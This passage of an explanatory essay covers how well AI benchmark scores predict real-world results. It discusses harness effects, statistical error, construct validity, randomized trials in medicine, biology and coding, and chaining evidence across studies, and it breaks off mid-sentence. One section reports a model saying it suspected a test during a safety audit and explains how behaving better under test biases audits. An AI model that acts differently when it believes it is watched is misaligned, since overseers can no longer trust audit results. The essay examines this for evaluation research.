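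Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing conversations greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results, so some of the apparent jump between the two models came from the harness.

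Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing the agent software moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by up to 11 points. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, moved by up to 15 points. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between competing models.

The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science test, through different hosts. The Decoder reports that the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with two of its 15 hosts and below 40% with two others. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, cut replies short or returned nothing. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer. The low scores therefore don't show that the model was less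 capable in science on those hosts, though their customers would still have received fewer right answers.

Scores from simple tests run through a reliable host are much steadier. Epoch AI found that most developers' self-reported GPQA scores were close to its own measurements. It also tried several prompts and randomness settings on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got averages between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond. It did not treat this spread as a real difference, because with only 198 questions the score varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

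### Margins of error

How much chance variation to expect in a score depends on what the score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The agency wants to know generalized accuracy, because tenants will keep asking questions that aren't among its 300.

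Suppose the agency drew the 300 questions at random from its archive, and one chatbot gets 84% of them right. The standard error of generalized accuracy is SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the marks and n is the number of questions. Using the same calculation as for the vendor's 94%, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 300), or 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 80% to 88%.

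That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the chatbot's answers can vary when they are asked again. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the marks comes from this inconsistency and the rest from differences in question difficulty. The standard error of benchmark accuracy is then √(0.25 × 0.84 × 0.16 / 300), or 1.1 points. Asking every question five times would reduce it to 0.5 points, but would reduce the standard error of generalized accuracy only from 2.1 to 1.9 points. An agency with money for 1,200 more replies should therefore spend it on new questions.

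For the same reason, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication. A developer can then truthfully report that its model beat a rival on a benchmark, even though a buyer has no good reason to expect it to do better on similar questions.

Asking every chatbot the same questions makes comparisons more precise. Suppose chatbot A gets 88% of the 300 questions right and B gets 84%. If each had answered its own random set of 300, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points, and a lead of 4 points could easily be luck. But if they answered the same 300 and their marks differed on only 24, with A right on 18 and B on 6, the standard error is √((24/300 − 0.04²)/300), or 1.6 points, and the interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points. The agency needs the marks for each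 question to calculate this, because it can't tell from the two percentages how often the chatbots' marks differed.

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. But questions often come in groups, such as ten about the same passage or the same tenant's file, and a chatbot that misunderstands the file will get several wrong. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between marks within a group. If the agency's 300 questions came from 30 files with ten questions each, and ρ were 0.3, the multiplier would be 3.7. The 300 questions would then give about the same precision as 81 independent ones, and the interval around 84% would widen to 76% to 92%. The bAbI routes are an extreme case, because for 47 models the 52 puzzles were in effect one puzzle repeated 52 times.

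Keller and colleagues recommend another tool, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b, where p is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, which connects the questions on the test to those outside it. An evaluator can add a term for groups of questions to handle clustering. Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the simple averages but had narrower intervals.

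The method can also show where a score comes from. Models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table task varied more between questions than on the logic task, but less when models answered the same question again. Someone who uses a model for table problems could therefore find out which kinds of question it fails on and give those to a person. This would work less well for the logic task, where a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model will answer the same question correctly again.

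These gains depend on the assumptions. If some "hard" questions are easy for a model and some "easy" ones are hard for it, a single difficulty value for each question is wrong and the interval may be too narrow. Evaluators can use the data to partly check for this, but not to check whether the questions represent the ones they care about.

Only 7.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues chose their questions by random sampling alone, while 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it therefore does not predict how the model will do with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Readers of the rest have to work out the margin of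 error themselves, and SD/√n is a reasonable start if they know n, the number of questions.

### Ranks and levels

Scores can be inaccurate measures of how good systems are and still rank them correctly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provides the best-known evidence. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new set of ImageNet test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing image classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed nearly the same, and improvements on the old photographs went with slightly larger improvements on the new ones. Someone who had used the old test to pick the best classifier would have chosen well but greatly underestimated how many mistakes it would make on the new photographs.

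This is less dependable for language models. One reason is that the classifiers Recht tested had mostly learned from the same ImageNet training photographs, whereas developers train language models on different data, some of which resembles particular tests much more closely than the rest. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Rankings that had differed between benchmarks then agreed much more closely.

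That result suggests that models have a fairly stable ranking by potential, which unequal preparation hides. The ranking is useful to a firm that plans to train a model further on its own documents. But the housing agency will use its chatbot as delivered. It is buying the vendor's preparation along with the model, so a ranking that removes the effect of that preparation could mislead it.

Desai and colleagues ran a smaller test of whether models keep their ranks when the set-up changes. They compared their results with those from HELM, Stanford's large benchmark collection, on 14 benchmarks and three models included in both. The scores sometimes differed greatly. On one benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 17.6% in their results and 85.1% in HELM's, partly because they had tested the chat version and the HELM result was for the base model. On ten of the benchmarks, the order of the models was fairly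 similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means identical order.

However, the figure of 0.74 overstates the agreement, because it leaves out the other four benchmarks, which Desai and colleagues set aside because their rankings disagreed with HELM's. Those four averaged 0.25, and the average over all 14 is about 0.60. Some agreement will also occur by chance, since three models can be ranked in only six ways.

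Ranks are enough when the decision maker has already settled on taking one of the systems and only has to choose which. If the agency has committed to buying a chatbot and the three cost the same, it only needs to know which is best for its tenants. A developer choosing between two versions of a model is in the same position. If one chatbot costs twice as much as another, the agency also needs to know how large the gap in performance is.

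Deciding whether to use a system at all requires knowing its level of performance. If the agency knows only that a chatbot ranked first of three, it can't compare the chatbot with its phone line or work out how many tenants will miss an appeal deadline. A safety rule that applies above a certain capability also requires a level. METR could not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous by showing that it ranked near other leading models, unless it already knew how dangerous those models were. Levels are harder to establish than ranks, because a grading fault or a change of harness that affects every system equally changes all the levels but not the ranks.

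### What the benchmarks measure

The claims so far have been about accuracy on a set of questions. Developers more often make claims about constructs, which may be capabilities, such as reasoning, or safety properties, such as lack of bias. Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark makers support such claims. Keyword searches and screening narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 445, which 29 expert reviewers then assessed.

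Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only about two papers in five therefore offered a widely accepted definition. In 61.2% of the papers, what they measured combined several abilities, so a single score can hide a weakness in one of them. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

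Of the papers, 53.4% presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. About a third compared the benchmark with other benchmarks of similar things (35.2%), with human performance (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). The standard for evidence was low, since papers counted even if they merely suggested that their design reflected users' intentions better. The percentages are also imprecise, because when two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

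Desai and colleagues examined more directly whether scores behave as the benchmarks' names imply. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar and four with the formatting problems described above. They sorted the remaining 48 by what each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. If the names are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergence), and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should rank them less similarly (discrimination).

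The capability benchmarks converged but did not discriminate. Excluding summarization, which did stand apart, benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly on average than benchmarks of different capabilities. An analysis of individual answers gave a similar result. Desai and colleagues used the formula with θ and b to predict held-back answers, first with one ability for both benchmarks in a pair and then with a separate ability for each. For reasoning paired with knowledge, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no more than for two reasoning benchmarks.

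A developer who reports reasoning and knowledge scores as two separate strengths therefore has little evidence that they are separate. Reasoning and knowledge may still be different things, since Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the tendency of larger and newer models to do better on nearly every test. They repeated the analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024 and got the same result, but each group still contained models of very different strength.

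Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Results from benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often disagreed, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower than among capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues say this doesn't necessarily make the benchmarks bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours. Either way, a good result on one bias benchmark gives a buyer only weak evidence about the next. Refusal was a partial exception, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as one would expect if the tests of each were working.

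The way a benchmark is scored seemed to affect how it ranks models more than its subject did. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, those scored by a judge model ranked models very similarly, and once the analysis allowed for this, sharing a subject did not make rankings any more similar. However, the judged benchmarks were refusal tests, so scoring method and subject largely overlapped, and the similarity may not be due to the judge models. The most useful case is a multiple-choice refusal test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that choosing the safe option from a list differs from refusing a user's harmful request.

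BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, shows that a test's name can misdescribe what it measures. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable". "Not answerable" is correct because the text gives no information about strength, and picking John appears to reflect a stereotype. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

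That difference alone would be modest evidence, because the other bias benchmarks disagree among themselves and BBQ could easily agree more with something else. The way the test items work is stronger evidence. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of the study, explained that a prejudiced model that recognizes the trick in a question will choose the neutral answer and pass, while an unprejudiced model that reads poorly may fail. BBQ accuracy can therefore overstate or understate a model's bias, and it will tend to rise as models get better at reading, whether or not they become less biased.

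Knowledge can distort a bias test too. In a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection, a model uses details including race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it scores worse if its predictions differ between groups. Incomes do differ between groups, so a model with more knowledge of them can get a worse score. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, and the correlation with knowledge was negative.

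Developers rely on BBQ nonetheless. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure in their collection that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A high score supports the claim that a model seldom relies on a stereotype when a short multiple-choice question gives too little information to answer it. An employer that wants to screen job applications with the model needs a different test, such as giving it the same application under different names and comparing its decisions.

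## From test results to results in use

Even a test that measures the right property can be a poor predictor of what happens once people start using a system. In Kane's validity argument, inferring results in use from test scores is the extrapolation step. The most direct evidence for it comes from comparing scores with a separately measured outcome. The housing agency could score 12 chatbots that other agencies already use on its 300 archive questions, then compare the scores with how often benefit officers had to correct each chatbot's advice over the next six months.

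### Validity coefficients and restricted range

Psychologists call the correlation between test scores and such an outcome the validity coefficient. A typical employment test has a coefficient of about 0.35 with later job performance. If scores and outcomes are jointly normally distributed, the chance that the higher scorer of two candidates is also the better performer is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 61% when r is 0.35 and 80% when r is 0.8. An employer that hires hundreds of people gains a lot from a 61% chance of choosing correctly, but the agency is buying one chatbot and would pick the worse of two products 39% of the time.

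Twelve chatbots give only a rough estimate of the coefficient. If the agency found a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87. The real uncertainty is greater if several of the chatbots run on the same underlying model, because those chatbots are likely to succeed and fail together.

Restricted range can make a good test look useless. In the Olympiad example, a correlation of 0.8 across the whole market fell to 0.32 among the leading models because their scores were close together. An analyst who knows the spread of scores in both groups can recover the full-market correlation with R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)), where r is the correlation in the narrow group and u is the full market's standard deviation divided by the narrow group's. With r = 0.32 and u = 4, the formula gives 0.8. The corrected figure is a fairer measure of the test, but a buyer choosing among the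 leading models needs the uncorrected 0.32.

The problem gets worse when every system scores near the ceiling, because chance then causes much of the difference between their scores. Suppose the true accuracies of the leading chatbots have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, as it would with 300 random questions at 94% accuracy. Then only 1 / (1 + 1.4²), or 34%, of the variance in the scores comes from real differences in accuracy. This multiplies any correlation with results in use by √0.34, so a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.29. With 3,000 questions, it would fall only to 0.46. Harder questions usually help more, because they spread the chatbots' true accuracies further apart.

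### Tests that predict some tasks and not others

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked whether four popular tests of common sense predict performance on eight other language tasks. They ran 23 open models from six families on all of them. To account for general ability, they also checked whether adding the common-sense scores improved predictions based on each model's size and its scores on grammar, mathematics and science tests. They fitted each prediction to five families and tested it on the sixth.

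Scores on the common-sense tests consistently predicted performance on two of the tasks. One requires a model to work out what a person with a mistaken belief will think, and the other to follow how objects change during a story. The scores also helped predict how well models handle presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. For three other tasks, including understanding indirect requests, they helped only under some scoring methods. They poorly predicted how well models recognize sarcasm and speakers' emotions.

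The tasks may explain part of that failure. The emotion task had only 31 items, so a model that got half of them right would have a standard error of 9 points, and nothing correlates strongly with a measure that noisy. The successes came from models that ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and a range that wide makes correlations larger than they would be among the leading models. The eight tasks were short multiple-choice tests, so a firm still wouldn't know whether the scores predict how its customers fare.

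Gevers and Daelemans also tested repaired versions of the four benchmarks, one of which Gevers had helped to make. The repairs removed faulty questions or reworded the original questions. The repaired versions predicted performance on the eight tasks no better than the original benchmarks did, but repairs are still worthwhile for anyone who makes claims about accuracy on the benchmark itself.

Weak correlations are less surprising when a test and an outcome have little in common. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles correlate only weakly with their standing on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. It concludes that intelligence tests predict general competence poorly. However, solving visual puzzles and writing replies that people like are different tasks, and users can prefer a wrong reply. A test that doesn't predict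 LMArena votes may still predict something a buyer cares about more.

### Comparing models and comparing people

A validity coefficient compares systems with one another, so the agency can't use it to learn whether tenants are better off with a chatbot than without one. The correlation between scores and results could be perfect even if every chatbot on the market gave worse help than the phone line. It could also be zero because all the chatbots help tenants equally, and then any of them would be worth having.

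The agency can answer the question about tenants with a randomized trial. It would let chance decide which tenants get the chatbot and which get only the phone line, then compare how many in each group claim the right amount. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in every other respect, so the agency can attribute a large enough difference to the chatbot. But a trial of a single chatbot involves only one test score, so it can't show whether higher scores lead to better results.

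In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, combined the two designs by randomly assigning workers to models of different strengths. The workers were 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

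Merali's study is some of the better evidence that differences between models affect people's work. Merali ranked the models by training compute rather than test scores, but models with more compute usually score higher too, so an agency that chose its translators' model by test score would probably have got faster and better translations.

A second paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising reports and analysing experiments. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

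Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and experienced professionals graded the quality of the results. The grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. When people did the same tasks with the models' help, the average was about 4.35 whichever model they had. Someone who relied on the grades for the models working alone would have wrongly expected people to produce much better reports with the strongest model than with the weakest.

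Merali's explanation is that people improved the weaker models' drafts but made the stronger models' drafts worse. Incentives may also have mattered. Participants earned a fixed $15 per task plus a $15 bonus for a grade of 5 or more, so some may have preferred to finish quickly. In either case, the cause is how people used the models. It is unclear why translators' grades improved with stronger models and consultants' grades didn't. Perhaps translators can accept a good draft almost unchanged while consultants feel obliged to rework it, but neither trial tested this.

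The 8% time saving is less certain than it appears. When Merali used training compute instead of release date, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less task time (p = 0.31). That result is compatible with anything from roughly 16% less time to 6% more.

### When the public asks the questions

A medical study found a larger gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs in use. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* was published in 2025 by a University of Oxford team led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. The team gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. The team randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they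 liked.

When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%. These participants did no better than those who used their own sources.

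The cause was the interaction between participants and models. A model working alone received the full written description, whereas a participant had to decide which symptoms to mention and then which of the model's suggestions to believe. Participants often left out important details, and some didn't adopt a correct suggestion when they got one. Neither tests of medical knowledge nor conversations in which another model played the patient predicted these failures. All three models date from 2024, and a newer model that asks more follow-up questions might do better.

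In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) use the term "user entropy" for the variation in how people phrase questions, interpret replies and adapt their work. They argue that evaluators should measure this variation but usually treat it as noise to remove. Their paper promotes their own testing programme and offers no results from it, but the Oxford trial supports their central point. The trial also shows a weakness in the housing agency's plan. The archive questions have an advantage over vendor-written ones because they are in tenants' own words. But a tenant who forgets to mention her lodger in the archive will also forget to mention him to the chatbot, and marking single replies doesn't show whether the chatbot would have asked.

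### Biology tests and laboratory work

Biology tests raise the same problem with higher stakes, because developers use them to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

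In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether mid-2025 models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

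Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). From the test scores alone, one might have expected a large difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 27% and 12%.

The models may still have helped. There were only nine successes in total, so the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide (0.24 to 2.62), and the trial could not rule out that access to models more than doubled the chance of success. On growing cells, an easier task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants with models than without got through. Hong and colleagues also pooled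 all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a benefit of 1.4 times on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

The gap probably has several causes. Laboratory work takes manual skill that written questions don't test, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask or when a reply is wrong. The models also made mistakes, often suggesting incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

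### From passing tests to finished software

In programming, part of the gap comes from what the tests leave out. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, and a program checks whether the model's patch (its proposed change to the code) passes the project's tests. Maintainers of such projects want more than passing tests before they accept a patch. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would, without telling them who wrote each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

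Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 points below their benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

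The gap is large under either calculation, but its size is uncertain because the baseline rests on only 47 patches. The 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Reviewers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse.

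Many patches were rejected for code quality, which the benchmark doesn't score. For example, some code was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Other patches failed to fix the bug or broke something else, and the automated tests had missed these faults. METR adds that a human programmer can normally revise a patch after a review, while the models had one attempt. A firm whose programmers will revise the model's work should therefore expect to use more of it than the acceptance rate implies. The results also matter for choosing a model, because GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models, a difference that benchmark scores alone don't show.

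Code that reviewers would accept still has to get through the rest of a company's process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling each engineer's accepted pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their earlier level. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, and the paper's main estimate is that AI raised the number by a factor of 1.46.

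Reviewers could not keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, but He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

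The company's records don't show whether models with better test scores led to more output. He et al. looked for jumps in output after three model releases, but they found an equally large jump in a month with no release. Employees had been using AI more every month, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that from the effect of better models.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence on this question. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought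 it to 180%. The effects also followed the timing of major model launches. More capable tools did lead to more coding, as rising scores on coding tests would suggest.

The increase shrank at each later stage of production.

| What developers produced | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
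| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage needs both human effort and the previous stage's output, and neither substitutes well for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights, output is (0.5·X⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is the amount of code and H is human effort. Doubling the code without more human effort raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

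These observational estimates come from public projects and cover about 30 weeks after adoption, so they could miss slower effects on releases. Matching with the previous year could also attribute to AI the effects of other changes between the two years. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet. Coding tests would not have predicted either problem, because they only check whether code works.

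### Delayed outcomes and models that recognize a test

Some outcomes appear only later, or only once people stop using the model. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability. For example, pupils may solve more algebra problems with a chatbot but fewer in an exam without it. The paper gathers cases of this and other failures from education, healthcare and software. Because its aim is to show a problem, readers can't use its cases to estimate how often good test scores lead to disappointing results.

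A score can also fail to carry over because the model recognizes that it is in a test and behaves better. Anthropic reported in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated safety audit. If a model misbehaved in none of those conversations but in 10% of the rest, the audit would find a misbehavior rate of 8.7% instead of 10%. The error would be larger if the model also recognized tests without saying so, or if the most serious scenarios were the easiest to recognize as tests.

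### What trials can't settle

Randomized trials also have weaknesses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Under these principles, researchers should measure the ability they care about, make sure access to AI caused any difference they report, state which people and settings the result applies to, collect enough data, and document the work so others can check it. Some of the threats to a trial's validity that the paper lists are specific to AI. People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, colleagues in different groups may share what they learn, and the developer may update the model during the trial. The remedies include monitoring what participants use, randomizing whole teams, and using one version of the model throughout.

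The biology trial followed much of this advice. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and blocked chatbots for the comparison group, and leaving out the four people who admitted using AI changed none of the conclusions. But they gave participants new models as developers released them, including GPT-5 around the sixth week. This was realistic, since people outside the trial could have switched too, but it means the result can't be attributed to any one model.

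The guidelines also recommend that researchers claim a new effect only when the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false positives, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. Few AI trials could manage this increase. The biology trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, even at the 0.05 threshold.

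The other difficulty is that developers can release newer models before a study is published. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They measured what beginners could do with mid-2025 models, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that newer models could make possible. Old trials can still help explain causes. For example, better models will make fewer errors in DNA sequences, but beginners will still need to learn to handle a pipette.

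It is also getting harder to find people who will work without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%, at a time when the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. When it ran a new trial, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable because the developers who expected to gain most from AI were probably the ones who declined. It believes developers had become faster with AI by early 2026, but the trial can't show by how much.

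Studies of company records avoid this problem but require stronger assumptions. In one such study, He and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 42% on average. Two other methods, which compare each adopter only with people who hadn't adopted AI yet, gave estimates of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual level.

A trial is much easier for an organization that has many users and can measure the outcome quickly. Suppose officers fully resolve 84% of housing questions by phone, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 88% with the chatbot. It would need about 1,200 tenants in each group. With 10,000 questions a month, it could enrol them in little more than a week. Checking the 2,400 cases at five minutes each would take one officer about 200 hours, or five to six weeks of full-time work.

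## Relying on results that someone else produced

Few evaluation users can run their own trial, so most rely on other people's studies. Suppose the housing agency knows that a chatbot gets 84% of its archive questions right, and reads that officers in another agency's pilot caught 90% of wrong replies before sending them. Multiplying the 16% of replies that are wrong by the 10% that officers miss suggests that only 1.6% of replies would reach tenants with a mistake. Both studies may be sound, but the 90% may not apply to the housing agency, because the officers in the pilot may have checked a different chatbot, on a simpler benefit, with ten minutes for each reply.

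Reynolds developed a procedure for checking arguments like this, called a projectibility audit. Projecting a result means extending it from observed cases to unobserved ones. The auditor describes the start and end of each inference in five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The end of one inference has to match the start of the next in every field. If they differ, somebody has to supply evidence that the result still holds despite the difference.

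His main example is a fictional law firm that wants to use a research tool built on a model with a high score on a fictional legal benchmark.

| Field | Developer's benchmark | Law firm's intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One build of the model | The model with its search index, prompts and a lawyer's review |
| Population | New questions written from set templates | Two kinds of research request in the firm's log |
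| Conditions | A fixed prompt, tool access and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

A salesperson could truthfully describe both columns as "legal tasks", yet they differ in every row.

Kane's validity argument already requires a coherent and complete set of inferences, and Reynolds concedes that Kane's framework can accommodate the whole audit. He proposes a separate procedure because different organizations usually produce the evidence about an AI product, and someone else combines it later. Kane warns that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, but someone first has to check that the inferences connect to one another.

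### Two ways a chain can fail

Separate studies can each be accurate and still leave part of a system untested. In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a search-based product. Neither study covers the case where the product fails to find an important precedent. If that happens on 20% of requests and nothing in the draft reveals it, a fifth of the final memos are seriously defective, even though both figures are still true. A firm using the product could close this gap by having lawyers list the relevant precedents in advance and checking every memo against the list.

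Reynolds calls this spurious adjacency. A careful reader can often catch it by comparing the five fields, without knowing any law. The problem is harder to notice when the studies match in every field but the support still doesn't transfer between them.

Suppose a firm tries two systems on the same 100 requests. The one with the higher benchmark score writes 10 defective memos and the other writes 40. Reviewers catch 45 of these 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that reviewers will miss 1 defective memo from the higher scorer and 4 from the lower scorer. But the lower scorer's mistakes are mostly invented citations, which are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 39 of its 40. The higher scorer mostly leaves out precedents, and reviewers catch only 6 of its 10. They therefore miss 4 defective memos from the higher scorer and 1 from the lower scorer, so a firm that relied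 on the prediction would have picked the wrong system.

The calculation went wrong because it used the wrong probability. Let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. Then

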